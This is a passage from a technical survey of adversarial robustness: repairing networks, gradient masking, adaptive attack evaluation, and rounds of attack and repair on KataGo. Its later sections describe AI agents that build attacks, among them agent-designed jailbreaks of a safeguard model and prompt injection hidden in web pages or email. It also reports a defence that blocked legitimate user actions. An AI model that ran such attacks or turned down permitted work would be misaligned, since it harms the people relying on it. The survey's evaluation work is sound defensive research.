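Efficacy was 100% in every row. For the photographs, the alternative was fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the listed inputs. It took more than an hour and lost 13 to 15 points. The 5.3-point figure slightly understates the drawdown, because Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers and report the one with the least drawdown on the same test pictures. On the digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better than editing the last layer, with 60.0 points of generalization and 3.2 of drawdown in under two seconds, but it gives no guarantee about points it did not sample. With only 10 lines, provable repair did better than fine-tuning.

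### New attacks on repaired pictures

None of those inputs came from an attacker. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test with adversarial examples. They used PGD to make the examples from handwritten digits, repaired networks on them, and then attacked the same digits again with AutoAttack. The table shows one fully connected network with 100 listed failures and a budget of 0.1. REASSURE, another provable method, adds corrections that apply only to inputs that turn on exactly the same units as a listed failure. PatchPro is Chi and colleagues' own method.

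| Method | Listed failures fixed | Other adversarial examples near the same digits fixed | Clean accuracy lost | Digits that withstood AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 100% | 47.5% | 5.6 points | 0% | 174 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 3.2% | 0 | 0% | 3,337 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 32 s |

The first two methods fixed every listed failure, yet AutoAttack found a new adversarial example near every one of the 100 digits. Their guarantees cover only the listed failures because the solver's conditions apply only to those. Within a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, so an attacker can choose from as many as $17^{3072}$ versions of the picture, of which the list contains one. Covering the whole region by checking its corners is also infeasible, because there are at least $2^{3072}$ corners.

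The two methods also show why broader edits generalize better but do more damage. REASSURE's corrections act in such small regions that they cannot harm other inputs, but they hardly help them. Sotoudeh and Thakur's edit changes weights that every input uses, so it fixed nearly half of the unlisted examples but made the network misclassify some clean ones. The damage can be much worse on larger networks. When Chi and colleagues applied the method to 200 adversarial examples at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 12.2 points on a ResNet-18 and by 50.2 points on VGG19, an older convolutional network.

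### PatchPro's modules

PatchPro leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small module for each listed picture. An indicator compares every input with the stored pictures. If the input is within the budget of one of them, PatchPro adds the output of that picture's module to the network's class scores. During training, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on how much any wrong class could outscore the right one anywhere in the region around the picture, and adjusts the module to lower it. Once the bound shows that no wrong class can win, no attack within the region can succeed. If training stalls, the algorithm splits the region in two, which makes the bounds tighter.

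On the digit networks, PatchPro proved the repair for up to 1,000 pictures at a time, in at most 21 minutes. For large image networks, the bounds are too loose and take too much computation, so Chi and colleagues estimate each region from sampled attacks, without a proof. These repairs still withstood AutoAttack on every listed picture, and the repair for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures took about an hour and a half.

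However, the indicator accounts for most of the repair. A system that stored a picture and its label could return that label for any input within the budget, without any module. A single module shared by all the listed CIFAR-10 pictures fixed at most 18.2% of them.

For pictures outside the list, PatchPro switches on every module trained for the class that the original network predicts. Chi and colleagues report that VGG19 then had 93.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as its clean accuracy and far above any network on RobustBench. But they chose the modules using the network's prediction for the unaltered picture, which a deployed system doesn't receive during an attack, so the 93.4% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. If an attacker has made the network classify a cat as a dog, PatchPro switches on the modules for dogs. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified inputs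 may get the wrong modules, and suggest detecting adversarial examples first, but reliable detection is as hard as robust classification.

### DeepPatch and repair programs

*DeepPatch* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also switches between two behaviours, but does so inside the network. It finds filters in a convolutional network that contribute little to robustness and trains replacements for them. For each input, one unit measures whether it looks more like the ordinary or the altered validation pictures, and later layers use the original or the replacement filters accordingly. Inputs closer to the ordinary pictures get the original network's answer, which protects clean accuracy.

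In tests on six networks and four datasets, Wei and colleagues report that DeepPatch kept clean accuracy and substantially raised accuracy on pictures altered by blurring or spatial shifts. The other methods they tested lost more than 15 points of clean accuracy whenever they exceeded 45% on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. DeepPatch trains on a large set of altered pictures rather than a short list of failures, so it is closer to partial retraining. An attacker who knows about the switch could look for changes that it treats as ordinary, leaving the network as weak as before.

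Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs* (2025), insert a short program just before a network's last layer. Each program overwrites up to ten of the 256 to 512 values entering that layer. One instruction, for example, replaces the 3rd value with the 100th plus 3.267. This is meant to replace values that attacks change a lot with combinations of steadier ones. A search scores about a million candidate programs of each length on 750 pictures and their attacked versions. The search is fast because testing a candidate requires rerunning only the last layer. The system keeps the 30 best programs that overwrite different sets of values and picks one at random for each input.

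On ConvNeXt, an ImageNet classifier with 22 million weights, this raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 7.69% to 77.38% and lowered clean accuracy only from 79.72% to 79.52%. The search took an hour, whereas adversarial training took 49 hours and reached 51.97% robust and 66.11% clean accuracy. But the robust accuracies were measured against Square, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen used one fixed program instead of 30, robust accuracy did not rise. The gain therefore depends on choosing the program at random, which obscures whether a different output came from the attack's change or from a switch of program. RobustBench excludes networks with random components for this reason.

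Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen did not test attackers who know the network's weights, and the Square attack was weak in some of their experiments. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their undefended network classified 60.30% of attacked images correctly, though undefended networks score about zero under AutoAttack.

A single program did help against a failure that always has the same trigger. One CIFAR-10 classifier contained a backdoor that made it give wrong answers when a picture had a small white square in the corner. The best program raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 15.89% to 43.06%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 72.26% to 70.69%.

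### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends provable repair to language by editing the second-to-last layer of BERT and DistilBERT, two small language models that classify text. A solver looks for the smallest edit that gives every text on a list of failures the right label by a set margin and keeps the labels of a protected set of texts. These conditions are only approximately linear, so the algorithm solves them, updates the weights and repeats, which took four to six rounds. The table shows results for DistilBERT on classifying texts as positive or negative, with 108 listed failures and 800 protected texts.

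| Method | Listed failures fixed | Ordinary texts correct | Unseen attack texts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 5.6% | 98.2% | 22.3% |
| LoRA on the same layer | 75.9% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| WARP | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |

WARP improves accuracy on unseen attacks the most, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary texts the most. LoRA fixed only three quarters of the listed failures, yet it lost less than a point on ordinary texts and still gained 34 on unseen attacks, so insisting on fixing every listed failure may sacrifice a lot of accuracy on ordinary texts. The side effects were larger on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. WARP fixed about 50 failures on that task, but accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 99% to between 84% and 86%, and accuracy on unseen attack texts rose by only 7 to 9 points.

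The trade-off depends on the sizes of the failure list and the protected set. Longer lists of failures improved accuracy on unseen attacks by up to 36 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 to 10 points. A larger protected set had the opposite effect, and without one, ordinary accuracy fell almost to zero. WARP also certifies a radius around each repaired text, but it measures that radius in the numbers entering the edited layer, and an attacker who changes one word may move those numbers well beyond it. The unseen attacks came from a fixed public collection, so the test does not show how well the repaired models would withstand attacks adapted to the repair.

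Two other recent methods first locate the neurons responsible for a failure. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) compares which neurons are active on clean and attacked inputs, then changes or switches off the suspicious ones without altering any weights. Editing one layer improved accuracy under attack by 55% on average. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each neuron contributes to the wrong answer, then searches for better weights for those that contribute most. Its repairs typically reduce accuracy by less than 2% and beat CARE, an earlier search method, by up to 5.78% on a score that combines repair with accuracy kept. CARE is a weak baseline, since it fixed at most 11% of the listed CIFAR-10 failures in Chi and colleagues' tests. As with any new version, a defender who uses either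 method should run new attacks on the edited network.

### When to prefer local repair

Local repair suits failures that a developer can describe completely. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best example, because the network takes only five numbers as input and each safety rule applies to a definite range of them. Chi and colleagues used PatchPro to repair 35 such networks, adding one module to each, in about 21 seconds per network. They proved that each repaired network obeyed the rule throughout the range, and no answer changed on 5,000 other test points. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method makes the smallest possible edit to the weights, but on the same networks it changed 88.8% of the answers on average.

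Repair also makes sense when the same input keeps appearing, such as a known malicious file that criminals redistribute unchanged, or when a fault needs a temporary fix while a new version trains.

Retraining is the better choice when the listed failures are only samples of a wider weakness, as adversarial examples for image classifiers usually are. To check for a wider weakness, the developer can hold out a fifth of the known failures, repair the network on the rest, then test it on the held-out failures and attack it again around the repaired inputs. If the repair fixes few of the held-out failures, or the new attacks succeed, the wider weakness remains. Even a successful repair needs the full regression test before release, particularly if the developer plans to add more repairs.

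## Testing whether a defence removes vulnerability or moves it to other attacks

Suppose a defence raises robust accuracy under PGD from 0% to 60%. The network may be harder to fool in general. It may be harder to fool with small pixel changes but easier to fool in another way, such as by rotating the picture. Or it may be as easy to fool as before, but PGD no longer finds the adversarial examples. The PGD score is 60% in all three cases, so the tester needs other attacks to tell them apart.

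| What happened to the vulnerability | Stronger attack, same threat model | Other types of attack |
|---|---|---|
| It fell | Score hardly changes | Scores at least as high as the undefended model's |
| It moved | Score hardly changes | Some scores lower than the undefended model's |
| The defence hid it | Score collapses | Scores may be misleading too |

The comparison with the undefended network matters because a defence can also leave other weaknesses unchanged. If the defended and undefended networks fail equally often on rotated pictures, the defence has not made the network worse at them.

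### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence masks its gradients if they no longer point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) distinguishes masking, which changes the gradient's direction but leaves the decision boundary where it was, from real robustness, which moves the boundary further from the picture. It treats masking as a matter of degree.

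For example, suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a value usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker who raises a value from 119 to 121 changes the rounded value from 112 to 128. The rounding prevents PGD from finding useful changes, but it doesn't rule them out.

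Gradients can also mislead an attack when the network behaves randomly, or when they are too small or too large to use. These faults often arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that extremely confident networks trained on voting data had gradients of zero because of the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking even in networks with no rounding or similar step.

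### The failures of 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and attacks designed to get around the masking defeated them.

Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences added no robustness. The original testers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the original ones and used only known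 techniques.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different strategies, before knowing how the attacks would turn out. The sample was not random, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

### Later re-evaluations

The same thing happened to Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions. It seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training, and its gradients looked like recognisable objects. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) retested it on 100 pictures from each collection at 8/255.

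| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Best adaptive attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

AutoAttack missed most of the adversarial examples against this defence, so a good AutoAttack score is not enough to show that a defence relying on randomness or unusual components is robust. Many robust networks have recognisable gradients, but this vulnerable defence had them too, so they do not guarantee robustness either.

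A simple check would have revealed the problem. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found one in only 60% of these tests, so it can't show that a defended network has none.

The evaluators also made a mistake in their first report, where a bug made the alterations up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program that uses no information about the attack.

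Some defences hold up when re-evaluated. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each picture before classifying it. One resisted attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed when the attacker used substitute gradients or no gradients at all. Another, designed to produce realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. Attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as expected if the defence was not masking its gradients, though substitute gradients sometimes worked better at a perturbation size of 16/255.

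Diffusion purification is harder to judge. It uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard versions had 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, an adaptive attack from 2025, while two newer versions held up much better. But this attack makes broad, smooth changes that the usual norms do not limit, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the original robustness was false. It could reflect a weakness to a different type of change. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, DiffBreak's creators also found that earlier tests had calculated gradients through the purifier incorrectly. At least some of the weakness had therefore been hidden. (Tests of privacy defences have the same fault, as *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found when simple adaptive changes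 recovered much more private information from most of them.)

### How far AI agents can automate the testing

An expert may need days to design an adaptive attack, so defenders would benefit if an AI agent could do it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether agents can. From over 600,000 papers, they found 46 whose defences they could still run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, with short, clear code. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and breaks the defence if its attack reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on unaltered images.

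| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the July 2025 conference version. In the first version, an attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, far less than an expert's time.

An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real defences, and on 20 of those it never got a usable version of the defended network running. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Breaking an implementation in the benchmark also does not prove that the original defence fails, because some of the implementations are simplified. All of these models have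 since been superseded, and the rise from 13% to 30% between two of them suggests that current agents would do better.

Newer results come from language models, where the attacker usually tries to get the model to give a forbidden answer or take a forbidden action. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that automated attacks on these models were slow and expensive, and that skilled people routinely did better. Five months later, *Claudini* (2026) let AI agents propose new attack algorithms, test them and build on the results without human help. Against one of OpenAI's safeguard models, their attacks succeeded on up to 80% of test requests, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms.

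*AutoDojo* (2026) automates tests of defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent reads. Five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. A cheap adaptive attack, which used another language model to rewrite the hidden instructions, worked against all of them except Progent. More generally, some defences that restrict the system around the model still gave protection.

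These results weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but an automated attack can still be too weak for a particular system. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, tested AutoDojo against agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutoDojo did little better than the original fixed attacks, so the paper left this test out of its main results rather than present it as evidence of robustness. The paper also found that a rival defence stopped more adaptive attacks largely because it refused more actions, including ones users needed. Tests of agents should therefore report how many tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks succeed.

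### Union accuracy

If an attacker can choose between several types of attack, a picture is safe only if all of them fail on it. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set. For $N$ inputs and $K$ attacks,

$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i^{(k)})=y_i\big]$$

where $x_i^{(k)}$ is the input that attack $k$ produces from input $i$. A single failure makes the minimum zero. AutoAttack combines its four attacks in this way, but within one norm and one budget.

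Union accuracy can fall while the score for every individual attack rises. Take ten pictures, numbered 1 to 10:

| Version | Resists pixel changes | Resists rotation | Resists both | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1–5 (50%) | 1–5 (50%) | 1–5 | 50% |
| New | 1–6 (60%) | 5–10 (60%) | 5 and 6 | 20% |

The new version's average score is ten points higher, but an attacker who can use either method now succeeds on eight pictures instead of five. Testers need to record the result of each attack on every picture, because they can't calculate union accuracy from the individual scores alone. If two scores are $a$ and $b$, union accuracy can be anything from $a+b-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of $a$ and $b$. For example, if both scores are 60%, union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

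### Conflicts between perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that on some tasks, robustness to one type of change rules out robustness to another. They use almost the same task as Tsipras and colleagues, in which an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can overwrite the many weak features but not the reliable one. A second attacker, limited in the $\ell_1$ norm, can make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2. This attacker can flip the reliable feature from $+1$ to $-1$ but hardly affects the total of thousands of weak ones.

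A classifier that uses only the reliable feature resists the $\ell_\infty$ attack but is always wrong under the best $\ell_1$ attack. The reverse is true of a classifier that averages the weak features. Every classifier faces this trade-off, because the average of its robust accuracies against the two attacks can never exceed 50%.

To see why, suppose the $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts the weak features of inputs with label $+1$, and the $\ell_1$ attacker flips the reliable feature of inputs with label $-1$. Both groups now have weak features typical of $-1$ and a reliable feature that is $+1$ in the same share of cases. They are statistically identical, so a classifier that labels 70% of the first group correctly labels only 30% of the second correctly. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies against the two attacks add up to 100%. Stronger attacks could only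 lower the total.

Results on this task may not hold for photographs, so Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against pixel changes of up to 4/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, changes limited in the $\ell_1$ norm, and small rotations and shifts. The table gives union accuracies on 1,000 test pictures.

| Training | $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks | $\ell_\infty$ attacks and rotations |
|---|---|---|
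| Undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 53.1% | Not tested |
| Rotations and shifts only | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Both types, using every altered picture | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both types, using only the worse of the two | 61.1% | 65.7% |

The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 71.0% robust accuracy against them, but that figure is a very misleading guide to how it does against an attacker who can choose the type of attack. The defence left the network's weakness to rotations almost unchanged, rather than moving vulnerability there from other attacks. Under the rotation attack, the undefended network classified 5.9% of pictures correctly and the defended one at least 8.7%.

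Training on both types worked much better. Without any conflict between the two, the network could have reached 66.2% in the first column and 71.0% in the second, the lower of the two specialised networks' scores in each case. It fell about five points short in both. Accuracy dropped further, from 65.7% to 56.0%, when the attacker could both rotate a picture slightly and alter its pixels, with a tighter limit on each change. On handwritten digits it dropped from 83.8% to 62.6%.

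The digit networks also show how a defence that works against one attack can mask gradients for another. Networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks learned to ignore any pixel darker than a threshold. This protects them because most of a digit image is black, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot raise black pixels past the threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can raise a few pixels far past it, but PGD never finds these changes because the gradient is zero below the threshold. A network trained on all three types of attack appeared robust to them all, but its accuracy fell to about 50% under attacks that do not use gradients.

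The computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types. Training against three ten-step attacks takes about 31 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 11 times for one. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this by sampling among the types during training instead of using all of them on every picture. This keeps the computation close to that for a single type, but adding types still doesn't ensure robustness to one left out of training.

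### Networks that become too insensitive

The attacks described so far change the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same. An attacker can also do the opposite, by making a small change that alters the picture's correct class while the network keeps its old answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the first kind of failure sensitivity-based and the second invariance-based.

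Suppose a change of size 0.3, just a few strokes, turns a handwritten 3 into an 8. If a defence guarantees the same answer for every change up to 0.5, it guarantees that the network will label the 8 as a 3. Raising this limit causes the same error on more pictures.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem on leading adversarially trained and certified networks. They found small input changes that altered the class according to human labellers but left the networks' predictions the same, in some cases provably. They also showed that defences against sensitivity-based attacks made networks less accurate on invariance-based ones, which is the clearest case of a defence moving a vulnerability to another kind of attack. They attribute this to features in standard datasets that predict the label too robustly. A network can rely on such a feature and ignore changes that matter to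 a person.

Robust accuracy and union accuracy both miss this failure because they count the original label as correct however the attacker has changed the picture. On the altered pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' human test, a network that always kept the original label would score 100% but mislabel roughly one in ten. Researchers can detect the failure by showing a sample of altered pictures to several people, without the original labels, and comparing the network's answers with theirs. If people often disagree with the original labels, the budget is too large for robust accuracy to mean much.

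### Robustness that carries over to unforeseen attacks

The best sign that a vulnerability has really fallen is better performance under attacks that the defence was not trained or tuned against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on a hundred ImageNet classes and tested them with attacks that include adversarial fog, snow, elastic warping and changes to compressed image data. Their score for attack $A$ is

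$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The score is the sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths, as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack. A score of 50 means the network does half as well as the specialised ones. Using six strengths matters because one network seemed to resist warping when the distortion was small but failed when it was larger.

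The last column of the table averages the scores for six attack types that were not used to train these networks. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
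| $\ell_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training clearly helped against new attacks, since even the lowest-scoring defended network in the table scored more than twice as high as the undefended one. But raising the $\ell_\infty$ budget from 4 to 32 improved the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks by 16 points while lowering the score against unforeseen attacks by more than 10 and reducing clean accuracy by another 13. A defender who measured only $\ell_\infty$ robustness would have chosen the wrong network. Training in the $\ell_2$ norm with a budget of 1,200 gave higher clean accuracy and a better score against unforeseen attacks than $\ell_\infty$ training with a budget of 8.

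These networks date from 2019, and later benchmarks are broader. MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, covers 16 defended models and nine attacks at 20 strengths each. *Auto-ART* reports that the models' accuracy under the worst attack for each picture was below random guessing, even where average robustness had improved. This result depends on which strengths the benchmark includes, because one very strong attack is enough to ruin the worst-case score. Still, it shows that better average robustness may give little protection against an attacker who is free to choose the attack. In April 2026, *Auto-ART* ranked worst-case robustness to several attacks first among five research gaps.

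### A test protocol

Before training, the defender should list every attack type that the defence is meant to stop, along with the attack budgets and what the attacker knows. The list should include combinations of types if a real attacker could combine them. The defender should also hold back at least two types that differ from those on the list, such as warping and fog if the defence trains on pixel changes. Once the defender has used a held-out type to choose a setting, that type is no longer unforeseen and the defender needs a new one.

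The tester runs all the attacks on both the defended and the undefended model, using the same pictures. For each model, the tester reports a union accuracy, which is the share of pictures classified correctly under every declared attack, and a separate score for each held-out attack type. If the defended model scores lower than the undefended one on a held-out type, by more than chance would explain, the defence has moved some of the vulnerability there. A few people should also label a sample of the altered pictures.

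At least one attack has to be adaptive, preferably designed by someone who did not build the defence. Having an AI agent try first takes little effort, but a defender should count only its successes as evidence. For language models, skilled people should also try to break the defence. A separate program should check that every successful alteration stays within the budget.

Several patterns suggest that the result is masked:

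| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one | Extra steps should help the attacker |
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one | The white-box attacker knows more |
| Robust accuracy rises as the budget grows | A larger budget allows every smaller change |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the picture with one from another class |
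| The attack misses adversarial examples that the tester has planted | A sound attack should find them |
| Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or restarts | The attack has not yet reached its full strength |

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the first two comparisons among the properties of healthy gradients, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports irregular results as the budget grew. A tester who sees any of these signs should improve the attack before reporting a score. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a common list of five such signs does not cover every case of masking, so a defence that passes the checklist still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

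## What repeated rounds of attack and repair achieve

A defence that passes every test today may fail against a new attack. The developer then repairs the network, and attackers look for another weakness. Repeating this makes the network safer only if each round leaves fewer weaknesses or makes the next one harder to find.

### Whether fixing bugs uses them up

Software developers have faced the same question for decades. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla examined four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. If researchers were using up the supply of bugs, they should have found fewer as each program aged, but none of the four showed a clear decline. Even with an analysis that deliberately favoured depletion, Rescorla estimated that the bugs had a half-life of about two and a half years, and could not rule out zero depletion. In that case, publishing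 bugs could do more harm than good, because with so many bugs an attacker would be unlikely to find the same one independently, but could use the published description against machines that had not yet been fixed.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), did find a decline in reported vulnerabilities. They used more precise data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and tracked the vulnerabilities already present in the version of May 1998. Reports of these fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that about two thirds of the original vulnerabilities had been found. Progress was slow, however. The median lifetime of a vulnerability was at least 2.6 years, and code added after 1998 contained another 53 known vulnerabilities.

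In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

All these studies count reports, and the number of reports also depends on how hard people look. In April 2026, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had found. An older Anthropic model had led to only 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", as The Next Web reported in *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The jump shows that many bugs had survived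 years of human searching. Holley's prediction will hold if later searches that are at least as thorough find fewer and fewer bugs.

### A simple model of repair

Suppose a system starts with $N$ weaknesses, and each patch closes one and opens $r$ new ones on average. After $k$ patches, the number left is

$$N-k(1-r)$$

The table shows what happens to a system that starts with 100 weaknesses.

| New weaknesses per patch, $r$ | Left after 50 patches | Left after 100 patches | Patches needed to remove all |
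|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 20 | 125 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Never |
| 1.2 | 110 | 120 | Never |

At $r=1$ the developer only exchanges old weaknesses for new ones, and at $r=1.2$ each patch increases the number of weaknesses on average. Even when $r$ is low, patching makes little noticeable difference if $N$ is very large. With 10,000 weaknesses and $r=0.2$, 50 patches would leave 9,960. An apparently endless supply of failures can therefore mean that repairs create new weaknesses, or that there were very many to begin with.

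Weaknesses in a network are harder to count than ordinary software bugs, because each picture has an astronomical number of altered versions, and it is unclear whether a thousand that fool the network for the same reason are one weakness or a thousand. Retraining also creates and removes many weaknesses at once. A tester can instead count the pictures on which attacks succeed. In the update from M3 to M5, attacks began to succeed on 126 pictures and stopped succeeding on 144, which is 0.875 new failures for each one repaired. That ratio holds only for one attack, one budget and one test set, and a stronger attack could change it.

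A better measure is the effort an attacker needs to find each new attack that works against the repaired system, in computation, queries or working hours. Measuring this does not require deciding where one weakness ends and another begins. If the effort rises from round to round, the repairs are helping, however many weaknesses remain. Ozment and Schechter suggested similarly that, for software, the cost of discovering a vulnerability may be more useful to know than the number of reports.

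Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, define a measure of robustness for game-playing programs as the least computation needed to train an opponent that beats the program in a stated share of games. Experiments can only give an upper bound on this amount, because someone may later find an attack that needs less computation.

### Repairing KataGo

Go is a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays it far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent that beat KataGo. This opponent, a network trained to exploit KataGo, leads it to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo does not recognise the danger in time. The opponent otherwise loses even to amateurs. People can learn this cyclic attack and use it without a computer,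 and novices can learn to defend against it.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired networks defended well against the original attacker, but researchers then trained new attackers against them. The new attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

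The table shows the cyclic attacks on successive KataGo networks. The computation is the extra training each attack needed beyond the earlier attack it started from, calculated from the totals Tseng and colleagues report. A visit is one step in KataGo's search before each move, and at 64 visits KataGo already plays better than people.

| KataGo network | Extra training for the new attack (days on one V100 graphics processor) | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
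|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% |

The attacker's win rate never returned to 97%, so the repairs helped somewhat. But there is no sign that each new attack took more training than the last. The fall to 293 days shows that an attacker who keeps earlier work can adapt it with fairly little training. It doesn't prove that attacks became easier, because the researchers did not train every opponent to the same win rate. The May 2024 attack still won 56% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits.

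Tseng and colleagues also found one attack of a different kind, the "gift" attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids it. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. Training the opponent took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

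### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

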